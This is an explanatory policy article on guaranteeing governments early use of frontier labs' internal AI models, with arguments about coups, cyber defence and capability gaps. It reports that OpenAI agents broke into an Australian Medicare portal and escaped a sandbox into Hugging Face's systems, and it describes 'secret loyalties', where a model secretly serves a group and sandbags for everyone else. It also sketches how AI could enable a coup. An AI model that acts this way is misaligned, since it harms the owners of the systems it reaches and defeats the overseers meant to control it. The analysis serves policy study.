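# Guaranteed Government Use of Frontier AI Labs' Internal Models

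## Internal AI models and the proposal to give governments use of them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and their staff use each new model before anyone outside can. For weeks or months it remains an internal-only model, which employees run on their own code and research while everyone else works with its predecessor, often without knowing that a successor exists. During that time, lab insiders (the executives and staff who can use or direct the model) have abilities that no customer, regulator or army has. One proposed remedy is to guarantee that governments can use these models for their own work as soon as lab staff can.

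### From training to general release

A model's weights are a very large set of numbers that training adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well and scores highly on the tasks its developers set. Anyone who has the file of weights can copy the model and, with enough chips, run it or train it further to change how it behaves. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a model, separate from the power used to train it. A user with more inference compute can run more copies of the model at once or let each copy reason for longer.

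Lab staff start using a model before it is a finished product. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this internal deployment and defines it as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The report notes that internal copies may have different safeguards from the copies customers later get. Safeguards are measures that limit what a model will do for its user: training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering out dangerous questions or answers, and monitoring for misuse. Some people inside the company, and sometimes other AI systems, also have privileged access to the internal copy, and the company can use it for its most valuable work, above all research on the next generation of AI.

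Stix and colleagues deliberately write of "systems" where most people would say "models". A system includes the weights plus the prompts and databases used with them, and those additions strongly affect what it can do. Two organisations with identical weights can therefore have rather different tools. Stix and colleagues also concede that outsiders know little about how labs run their internal deployments, so much of their account concerns what labs could do.

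*Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the Trump administration, lists the main steps in turning a trained model into a product. Engineers have to train the model to refuse harmful requests, improve its performance at the tasks customers care about, and build infrastructure that makes it cheaper to run, since a company may be able to afford to run a model for its own staff but not for millions of users. This work takes at least weeks and sometimes much longer. OpenAI, for example, announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later. The institute estimated that the time this work takes put internal models about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026.

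An agency that received a model on the same day as lab staff would get it before most of this work was done. The model would be more expensive to run, less polished, and less likely to refuse requests. Fewer refusals may well help an agency look for flaws in its own software, but they would be less welcome to citizens worried about what else the agency might ask the model to do.

Safety concerns have recently become a more stubborn obstacle to release than ordinary engineering. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who described internal models so powerful that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. According to these sources, people at both companies are debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and keep them for internal use. The sources are anonymous,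 and a debate among staff is far from a company decision. But an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed new safety requirements that could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company may hold back even if doing so hurts the company. Stix and colleagues wrote in 2025 that labs might use a growing number of systems only internally, possibly for as long as those systems are in use. A government that waits for release would never get to use such a model.

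After using a model internally and before releasing it generally, a lab now usually gives it to trusted partners, which are selected outside organisations. The usual purpose is defensive. If a model is good at finding security holes, early access gives the maintainers of important software time to close them before attackers get the same tool. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a handful of partners under the name Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar consortium named Daybreak. Until the summer of 2026, the labs chose the partners, which included government agencies. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report that relies on two unnamed people, says that the White House then began deciding which organisations could have the newest models. The extent of this control is in dispute, because a White House official told CNBC that the White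 House does not give approvals for private companies' releases.

General release comes last, and the public may not get the same model. Anthropic's public model Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 with weaker abilities in cyber work, biology and AI research. Some companies have released no model at all. The America First Policy Institute gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started.

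### What one unreleased model can do

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts it had produced with an internal model. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* that they fall into 372 families of results, that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Professional mathematicians had not solved these problems. The model succeeded on roughly one in eleven if each family answers one of those problems.

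Internal use of a model can begin soon after training starts. OpenAI wrote in a notice of 21 September, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that it had begun training the model 24 days earlier, on 28 August, and that the model had already resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. The model was still not public at the end of November, three months after training began.

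OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* also estimates that the average result took about as much inference compute as three hours of "thinking" by ChatGPT Pro, the expensive tier of the company's public service. The hardest problems took far more. OpenAI reported 88 hours for its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. A user with the same weights but a tenth of the computing power would have had to drop some of the problems.

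Some of this mathematics is unsound. Only about 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warns that the other results may contain errors. It withdrew the first papers less than 24 hours after publication, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly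 grave ones. The results that a computer has checked are more reliable, though people still have to judge whether the formal statement captures the question and whether the answer matters.

OpenAI had done something similar before. Quartz (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had used Astra, then awaiting public release, to solve ten problems that had each been open for at least a decade, and that in that case all ten solutions had complete Lean proofs.

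Mathematicians noticed the asymmetry at once. The independent advisory group that OpenAI had consulted, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, warned of a "two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field" and asked labs to stop testing hard problems on private models. The proposal for governments responds to much the same complaint, but would give them a share of the use rather than ask labs to hold back. Secrecy is also less of a concern in mathematics than in hacking, because a lab has every reason to publish a theorem it proves but no such reason to reveal that its internal model is unusually good at breaking into computers.

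### Using a model and testing it

Operational access is the right to use a model for an agency's own work. People often confuse it with access for testing, and the phrase "government access to frontier models" can mean either.

A testing institute and a security agency could use the same model with strong hacking skills for different purposes. The institute wants to know how dangerous the model is, so its staff test whether it can break into an imitation network. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites an evaluation of this kind, in which a model carried out more than 246 separate actions to infiltrate a simulated copy of the network of Equifax, the American credit bureau that hackers breached in 2017. A security agency would use the model to find holes in its own networks so it could close them, and would want to repeat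 the search as its software changed.

A test can be finished in days or weeks, on the lab's own machines, with made-up data. Regular use needs ongoing computing power, and the agency must expose its real systems, including their weaknesses, to the model, which it may not want to do on a company's servers. A testing institute can also do its whole job without making the government any better able to defend a network or do anything else, because the lab's staff would still be the only people with the tool.

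Policy documents do not always distinguish between evaluating internal models and using them. The America First Policy Institute wants agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Treasury both to evaluate internal models and to harden networks with them, and it calls both "access". Other writers on internal models have asked for less than government use. A 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief urged the US government to learn what these models can do and to help protect them from Chinese theft. Stix and colleagues recommended that labs share information about capabilities and safety measures with selected agencies.

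### The proposal

The proposal would guarantee that a government can use a lab's most capable model for its own work as soon as the lab's staff begin substantial use of it. The aim is capability parity, meaning that the government can use models as capable as those lab insiders use. This requires cutting the access lag, the time between a model's first substantial use inside the lab and its first operational use by a government, to nearly zero. The government would have a right to use the model whether or not the lab ever planned to release it, and would not need an invitation to join the trusted partners. Supporters hope this will keep a few insiders from holding powers that no public body can match, which in the worst case could be enough for a coup.

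The America First Policy Institute has published a similar proposal as the second of three options. The President could require top companies to submit a new model to a set of agencies as soon as its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold and equal or exceed the best otherwise available inside the company. The other two options, a voluntary version of this arrangement and periodic reports on what the internal models can do, are weaker. The institute's reasons are mostly about foreign theft and espionage, and its concern about lab employees is about foreign nationals. Someone worried about a lab's chief executive would want different recipients and rules.

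As of December 2026, no government is known to have a guarantee that it can use a frontier lab's internal models. The closest U.S. measure is Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, but its access and testing framework is voluntary and covers only models that a lab plans to release to outsiders. Other U.S. government contacts with the labs also provide no guarantee of use. Moon (2026), in *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*, described a request that Meta share its models for review. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) concerns the Commerce Department's testing body, which assesses models and has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader.

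The US government has shown that it can restrict access to AI models, but this power does not let it use models it doesn't know about. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign persons access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, and in response Anthropic temporarily cut off all users. But according to the America First Policy Institute, a reportedly leaked copy of the order named only those two models, and a successor to Mythos that reportedly finished training later that month was not covered.

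Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that the White House had not published its framework for reviewing frontier models, although large companies had seen it. Unpublished terms could give agencies more than the public order does. A voluntary arrangement would still not be a guarantee, because a lab could leave it.

Anyone who drafts a guarantee, or has to judge a draft, must settle these matters:

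1. What it is for. Checking the power of lab insiders and defending public networks are different jobs.
2. Whether the same model would in fact give a government the same power as the lab.
3. Which event inside the lab starts the clock.
4. Which agencies receive the model, and whether legislatures and courts do as well as the executive.
5. Whether allied governments get it too.
6. Where the model runs, and so whether the weights ever leave the lab. National laboratories are one candidate.
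7. How much inference compute the government can count on.
8. The terms of use: which safeguards stay on, which purposes are off limits, and who can read what officials type.
9. What makes the promise binding.
10. What agencies have to do beforehand so that their staff can get results from the model.
11. How an outsider could tell that the model on offer really is the best one the lab has.

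## The case for keeping government capability level with the labs

A government could want the labs' internal models because it fears the people who run them, or because it fears foreign powers that might steal from the labs. Either fear leads it to demand that officials get the models about as early as lab staff do, but the other terms it needs depend on which fear it has. A guarantee justified by one fear but written with terms meant for the other may address neither.

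### From exclusive access to a seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, states the first fear most fully. It assumes AI far stronger than any that existed at the time, able to outdo the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. The coup argument depends on such systems being built, but the separate argument about defending networks does not.

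If AI systems that can replace human workers do arrive, and each copy needs no more computation than a human brain, a company could run millions or billions of copies around the clock by 2030. Whoever directs them could do without many of the soldiers, engineers and officials whose freedom to refuse has always limited plotters. Forethought accepts that if everyone had the same abilities, a small group would still struggle to take over because others could hold it in check, so the danger comes from those abilities being unevenly distributed.

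Rising costs may leave only a few AI developers, and the first to automate its own research could pull far ahead of the rest. Security rules inside that company would keep the most dangerous abilities from ordinary staff, but a chief executive could demand an exemption. Once AI systems do the research, the company no longer has to give many human researchers access at all. If research speeds up enough, keeping a model internal for even a few months could create an enormous gap between what insiders and outsiders can use. Insiders might also hide the gap, since no rule at the time required them to publicly disclose what their internal models could do.

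Davidson and his co-authors then describe how a small group could use such a lead to take control of a state. It could hack the army's autonomous weapons, once the army has many of them. It could secretly design weapons and build them in automated factories, with no human workers to raise the alarm. It could also use more familiar methods. Superhuman political advice could help it win elections and exploit gaps in the constitution, or it could break into military communications and convince officers that a coup had already succeeded. The group would not need to defeat a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept everyone else from intervening.

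Sharing access reduces the imbalance in capability, which helps more against some of these routes than others. Officials with an equally good hacking model can look for the same vulnerabilities and fix them. An opposition party with a model equally good at strategy has a chance of seeing the manoeuvre coming. But a defence ministry with the same skill at designing weapons might still not know that a secret factory exists, so inspectors would be more useful there than access to a model.

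Forethought also envisions sharing access well beyond the government. Its list of possible recipients includes the company's board, a large number of its employees, auditors, regulators, members of the executive and the legislature from more than one party, officials of trusted foreign governments, journalists and academics. Forethought says these people should get the same level of access as the head of state and the company's executives. Its five illustrative coup scenarios show why. A company's chief executive stages only one of the coups. The plotters in the other four are a president, another head of state, a group of military officers and the head of a government AI project.

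### Which abilities to share, and with whom

Forethought weighs the risk of a coup against the risk of proliferation, in which terrorists or hostile states gain a dangerous capability. If only one actor has the capability, the risk of a coup is very high, and Forethought strongly advises against this. Giving the public access removes any exclusive advantage, but it also gives the capability to terrorists. Forethought therefore favours giving dangerous capabilities to several trusted recipients who can monitor one another's use.

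Barring everyone from using a capability is safe only if nobody can get around the safeguards, because the first person to do so would become its sole user. This matters for labs whose employees now talk of withholding future models from the public on safety grounds. If a lab's executives keep using a withheld model, the situation moves closer to one in which a single actor has the capability, even if the lab has a responsible reason for withholding it.

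The advice differs for each kind of ability:

| Ability | Who should have it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | At first, only people securing critical systems, especially in AI labs and the military; others later | Several parties monitor the work, in case someone exploits a flaw instead of fixing it |
| Military research | A narrow group | Several government bodies oversee development and deployment |
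| AI research | Lab employees, auditors and testing institutes | No team or group of executives has a much better model or far more computing power |
| Strategy and persuasion | The public where possible; otherwise employees, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments | Officials may not use it for partisan ends |

A promise to give "the government" early use of "the model" fits the first row reasonably well and the others badly. In AI research, Forethought mainly wants staff and auditors to be able to catch an executive who tampers with the next model. In strategy, if the ruling party received the model and the opposition did not, the ruling party would gain the advantage that sharing was supposed to remove.

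A practical problem is that one general-purpose model may have all four abilities, so an agency that receives it to patch servers also receives a tool for political strategy. A lab can make versions that are weaker in chosen fields, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A drafter could require different versions for different recipients, or could give them all the full model and police how they use it. Making different versions requires more engineering before access can start, which shortens the early access that the guarantee was meant to secure.

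### The national-security argument

The America First Policy Institute starts from the premise that agencies cannot defend against abilities they do not know about. It sees four problems with models that labs use only internally. The government cannot see them, although thousands of company employees may have used them. A foreign power could steal one and gain better hacking and bioweapons abilities than American defenders have. An employee could misuse one, for example by automating attacks on American infrastructure for the Chinese authorities. Finally, restrictions that name one model do not apply to its successor.

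The worry about employees rests on rather shaky numbers. The institute says over half the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals, and perhaps as many as half of all researchers there are unvetted Chinese nationals. If both figures were right, the great majority of the foreign researchers would be Chinese. Even then, nationality would be poor evidence that any particular person was a spy. But a disloyal employee of any nationality would still be dangerous with an unrestricted model.

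The institute's case for operational access, as opposed to better information, depends mostly on defensive cyber work. The other problems can largely be addressed without it. Regular reports would deal with most of the lack of visibility, restrictions could follow a model's capabilities instead of its name, and the obvious protections against a disloyal employee are vetting and monitoring inside the company. Theft is harder to address without government use of the model, because defenders need a model about as good as the stolen one to find and repair vulnerabilities before the thief can exploit them. The same repairs would blunt an employee's attack. But operational access also raises the risk of theft, since each additional site that holds the weights is one more place to steal them from.

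Both arguments support giving the people who protect critical systems a powerful hacking model before it spreads. A guarantee limited to this kind of cyber defence could satisfy supporters of either.

Beyond that, the two proposals differ on who should get access and to which models. The institute's guarantee would give security and financial agencies access to models that are good at hacking, and might later extend to models that pose biological weapons risks or other dangers. It would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but brilliant at political strategy. Forethought would take such a model seriously and would want legislators from several parties, as well as people outside government, to have access to it.

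The institute and Forethought disagree most sharply about the labs' own staff. The institute considers wide use among employees a security weakness, while Forethought considers it a safeguard, because an executive can hide less from a large staff with equally good tools. When the Commerce Department barred Anthropic's foreign employees from Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reduced the number of people who could leak or misuse the model and, by Forethought's reasoning, the number who could monitor the executives. A drafter cannot fully address both concerns and has to decide which danger is greater.

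### How Australia learned of a break-in

Both arguments assume that governments learn late what happens inside labs, as the Australian government did in 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

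OpenAI later told the agency responsible, Services Australia, that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a private account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, so the damage was small.

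OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs. On 10 September it emailed a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there did not see the message for almost 36 hours, and the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email. Anthony Albanese, the Prime Minister, complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*.

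The 83-day gap between the break-in and the email is a weaker argument for keeping governments level with labs than it seems. OpenAI itself may not have known about the break-in for as many as 54 of those days, and officials with the same model as OpenAI's staff would not have known either. At least 29 days passed after the security team had written up the incident, and a legal duty to report within a few days would have removed most of them. Canberra was responsible for the further nine days of delay after the email.

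With operational access, Services Australia could have used a comparable model to test its own portal before June and perhaps found the flaw first. It may not have needed a frontier model, though. A visitor could exploit the flaw without a password, so an older model or an ordinary security review might also have found it.

Calling the agent "internal" also doesn't mean that it ran on an unreleased model. Information Age describes an agent without the typical safeguards of public models, but a lab can make such an agent from a model already on sale by leaving the safeguards off. The same caution applies to another case that ITPro mentions. In July OpenAI admitted that its agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Both cases are good evidence that AI agents working inside a lab can reach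 other people's computers, but weaker evidence about the gap between internal and public models.

These incidents were also accidents. OpenAI said of the Australian case that its models "took actions we did not intend", and an agent's misbehaviour in a test is very weak evidence of whether executives would plot against a government. It does lend some support to the concealment step in Forethought's argument. If a company may need weeks to find an unwanted intrusion among billions of runs, an outsider would have a poor chance of spotting a deliberate one by people who controlled the records.

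### Remedies that stop short of a guarantee

The least burdensome alternative is to make labs report what their internal models can do but let the labs decide how to use them. The Biden administration proposed a federal reporting rule, which its successor dropped. Winter and Bullock (2026) write in *Radical Optionality* that the rule's total burden would have been about five companies each emailing the Commerce Department every few months. Forethought would go further and have labs disclose who is using their AI, for what purposes and with how much computing power.

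Information of this kind can show the government what insiders have been doing with a model, whereas a copy of the model only lets an agency work out what they are able to do with it. A government that learns of a plot early enough can still send the police. For someone who mainly fears a lab's chief executive, good reporting may therefore be worth more than access to the model, as long as the insiders' lead is small enough for ordinary state power to stop them. If their lead is large, the government might know everything and still be unable to do much about it.

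Reporting does less to address the fear of theft. The America First Policy Institute doubts that awareness is enough, because agencies that protect networks need the hacking ability itself. For example, a report that a model can break into bank networks does not identify which servers a particular bank needs to fix.

Public release would do the most to end exclusive access, and Forethought recommends it for most abilities. As a substitute for guaranteed government access, though, it has two weaknesses. A responsible lab would hold back the abilities most useful to a plotter, such as weapons research and advanced hacking. Release also comes with a delay, so the lab would still have newer abilities than everyone else. A two-month delay is tolerable when models improve slowly, but it becomes alarming as progress speeds up.

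Governments could also build their own models. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Sitaraman and Pascal propose data centres and models that the government owns and runs with its own staff, alongside private ones. Their main reason is independence. They cite Elon Musk's control of Starlink, the satellite network on which Ukraine's forces relied, and warn that a contractor may withhold a critical service because its leaders disagree with government policy. This is also a problem for guaranteed access, because a government that relies on a lab's model to check the lab depends for part of its defence on the people it is worried about.

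Critics of public AI object that it would be too expensive, too slow and redundant when private models already exist. Sitaraman and Pascal have a good answer to the redundancy objection. They argue that a public model would complement private ones, give the government a fallback and do work that companies neglect because it earns nothing. To show that the government can move quickly, they cite the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, the internet and Operation Warp Speed. These examples show that the American government can achieve great things quickly, but in the Manhattan Project and Apollo it was not trying to catch up with several companies that had already built the product.

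Funding is also a difficulty. The President had requested $455 million for a Department of Energy AI initiative, and the authors doubt that this would be enough. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest single training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. A public model a year behind the frontier would still be useful for much government work, and nobody could switch it off from outside, but it would not match what lab insiders have.

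The paper also proposes regulating AI companies somewhat like public utilities. One such rule would make model developers serve all customers without favouritism, as railways once had to. This would help an agency that a lab refused to supply, but the rule would not apply to a model before release, because an internal-only model has no customers unless the rule counts the lab's own staff.

Winter and Bullock propose a broader approach in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on being ready to act. Besides reporting, they want independent audits and better security at the labs. They want the Commerce Department's testing body to have a permanent legal basis and more money, and they want government to find ways to hire experts whose private salaries can exceed government pay by orders of magnitude. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers.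 California's law on frontier AI protects only certain employees who deal with catastrophic risks, whereas a federal bill would cover people who report "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety even when nobody has broken a law.

Much of this would help whether or not the government also had the models, since access is of little use to an agency if nobody there is competent to use it. Whistleblowers could be especially valuable against a scheming executive, because they can report intentions as well as capabilities. But whistleblower protections would fail in the situation that worries Forethought most, where AI systems have replaced the researchers and hardly anyone is left to blow the whistle.

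Winter and Bullock also take seriously the objection that a more capable government could entrench itself and punish its enemies. For that reason, they leave wider emergency powers off their list and prefer measures that help a government protect its citizens without giving it an equal ability to threaten them. Reporting rules and safety tests meet that standard fairly easily, but operational access does not, because a model that can find vulnerabilities in a ministry's network can also find them in a newspaper's. Supporters of a guarantee would have to show that the danger from lab insiders or foreign thieves is large enough to justify the extra power, or write terms that keep officials from using it against the public.

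## Whether the same model gives a government the same power as the lab

The power officials would gain from a lab's internal model depends on what else they have. An agency with an equally capable model and nothing more might get a small fraction of the lab's results. In some fields it might get far more, because it has police officers and soldiers, which the lab lacks.

### What a user needs besides the model

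To get results, a user needs the model, inference compute, skilled people, supporting software, data, freedom from safeguards and the legal authority to act. A guarantee of access alone supplies only the model, so the agency must find the other six itself.

Labs use a lot of inference compute. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. In a filing for its stock market listing, the company also disclosed what its own use of Claude would cost a customer. Rai reported in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that in April this sum passed the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding stock awards. To use Claude as heavily, an agency paying list prices would have needed a budget larger than the lab's payroll.

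Skilled people set the tasks and judge the answers, and even a lab runs short of them. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an Anthropic study in which AI agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. An agency whose staff had never used AI agents would probably do worse. It would also need software that assigns tasks to the agents, gives them tools and records what they do. The agents would need data to work on, such as the source code of the programs the agency wants to secure.

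Forethought noted in 2025 that lab employees also get "helpful-only" versions with few guardrails. An agency with the customer version might find that the model refuses the requests the agency wanted it for. A contract that permits those requests may not help, because developers can train refusals into the weights. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who worked for a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, imagines the American military discovering this after it has won the legal argument.

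Legal authority is the one input an agency may have that a lab lacks. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, reports in June 2026 suggested the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. A company that broke into those networks on its own initiative would probably be committing a crime.

### A lab and an agency with the same model

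Suppose a lab and an agency use the same model to look for security flaws. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Each copy of the model finds one suspected flaw a day. A person then has to check the flaw and arrange a repair, and one person can do this for 20 flaws a day. The lab runs 10,000 copies and has 500 people to check what they find. The agency runs 1,000 copies and has 10 people. The number of flaws that either organisation deals with in a day is the smaller of two quantities:

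copies × 1, or people × 20.

| Case | Flaws found per day | Flaws staff can check per day | Flaws dealt with per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Agency | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Agency with as much compute as the lab | 10,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Agency with 50 people | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Agency with 10 people and a model that refuses half its requests | 500 | 200 | 200 |
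| Agency with 50 people and a model that refuses half its requests | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |

The agency has a tenth of the lab's computing power but gets a fiftieth of the lab's results. Raising its computing power to the lab's level would not improve its results, because its 10 people could still check only 200 flaws a day. Hiring another 40 people would multiply its results by five, and only then would more computing power help. Refusals don't reduce the agency's results while it is short of people, but they would halve them once it has enough.

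Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, makes a similar point about programming at Anthropic, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a fixed limit. For example, if that other work originally took half of everyone's time, output could at most double.

Real bottlenecks are usually looser than this. An agency short of people could have more copies of the model check the findings, so computing power can make up for some of the missing staff. But even at Anthropic, with all its computing power, human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

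The agency has an advantage over the lab if the flaws are in the agency's own servers, because it can give the model the source code and the passwords, while the lab would have to break in first.

### What the lab keeps after sharing

If the agency uses the model through the lab's servers, the lab still holds the weights and can alter the model or cut the agency off. If the agency gets its own copy of the weights, it escapes that control, but the lab still has the original and everything it needs to train a better one.

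A lab can't easily hand over the ability to train a better model. According to jhallard, labs have no settled recipe for a frontier model and depend on luck, a few researchers and unwritten knowledge. A government can take the datasets and training code, but not that knowledge. Meta hired leading researchers from its rivals with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but jhallard judged that it still hadn't caught up.

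An agency that receives one model and no successors therefore has what jhallard calls a "depreciating asset", which falls behind the frontier within a quarter. A guarantee that covers every new model solves this as long as the lab complies. The lab would have to hand over models often. Anthropic, for example, finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

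The lab's staff also know which tasks the model fails at and may know which prompts get around its safeguards. If an agency uses the model to guard a network, those staff are unusually well placed to fool the model.

In the worst case, someone at the lab has deliberately trained the model to secretly serve a particular person or group, which is called a secret loyalty. Forethought describes how such a model could help that person or group fully, deliberately do poor work for everyone else, and give their opponents misleading advice. The model would then be much more useful to the lab than to the agency, even though both had identical weights. In 2025 Forethought thought it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent model unnoticed, because it takes a lot of technical work. It expected this to become much easier once AI systems could do that work for a chief executive.

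Finally, the lab can use each new model to help build the next one. An agency doesn't build models, so it can't get this benefit no matter how early it receives them.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. On the scale Anthropic used, which the research organisation Epoch AI devised, a model leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and it was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

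This doesn't show how much faster the research goes. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did that part instantly while everything else went on as before, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Any larger gain would have to come from the work Claude shares with people.

Anthropic's published estimates are higher than 1.35, though they don't claim a doubling. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 from the technical document published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) The corresponding document for Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7.

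The best outside evidence is a newer report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing researchers and examining internal data, including results from unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Scores on Anthropic's version of a standard capability index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

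METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

METR's estimate of a doubling is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

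Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, but he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

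In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This is the most dramatic figure, but it deserves the least weight. METR called the polls very weak evidence, partly because one person's productivity is different from the speed of a whole company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, citing its small sample and how it framed its questions.

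AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic by a good deal. The overall pace has plausibly doubled, but this is unproven. METR found no obstacle that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. The evidence covers only one company.

A government that received every new model on the same day as lab staff would also receive its successors, so faster research alone would not put the government behind. It would fall behind if the lab hid a model or stopped complying. If the pace of progress had doubled, that gap would grow about twice as fast as before, and a two-month lead would equal four months of progress at the old rate.

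Officials who watched only public models might miss the change in pace. As thezvi points out, one can argue from the public models that the pace hasn't changed apart from a jump at Mythos, but the unreleased models rule that out. Even the public models are becoming a less reliable guide. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned in November that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

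### What only the state has

A government can arrest a chief executive, change the law and send troops to a data centre. It also has classified data that a lab's models have never been given. jhallard lists several ways a government can pressure a lab without using force, such as redirecting its chips and electricity, causing problems with its researchers' visas, or pushing its way onto the board.

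These powers make parity unnecessary while the lab's lead is modest. If plotters have a model two months better than everyone else's, the government can still arrest them at home and cut off electricity to their data centres. Parity starts to matter when the model could disable the state's forces, because by then the government needs to have already found and fixed the flaws in those forces' systems.

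jhallard argues that coercion defeats itself. Researchers leave, investors take fright, work slows down, and the government ends up in control of a company that is no longer at the frontier. This is a strong argument against seizing a lab to get better contract terms. It offers plotters little protection, since a government that is trying to stop a coup will not care that the lab's next model is late.

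The balance may shift as labs automate their research. jhallard expects a lab run by 15 executives to be easier for a government to control than one that depends on 200 researchers who can walk out. A government can detain 15 people quite easily, provided it acts before they have the means to resist.

Giving a government the same model as the lab is dangerous when the plotters are officials, because the state has powers the lab lacks. Forethought observes that governments often don't have enough staff to use their legal powers fully. Cheap AI labour would let a leader watch far more people and prosecute opponents selectively. A lab has no prosecutors to direct, so equal models would leave the state much stronger in surveillance and law enforcement. In its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, Anthropic held out against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according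 to The Cairo Review. A government has far more opportunity than a company to use a model for either purpose.

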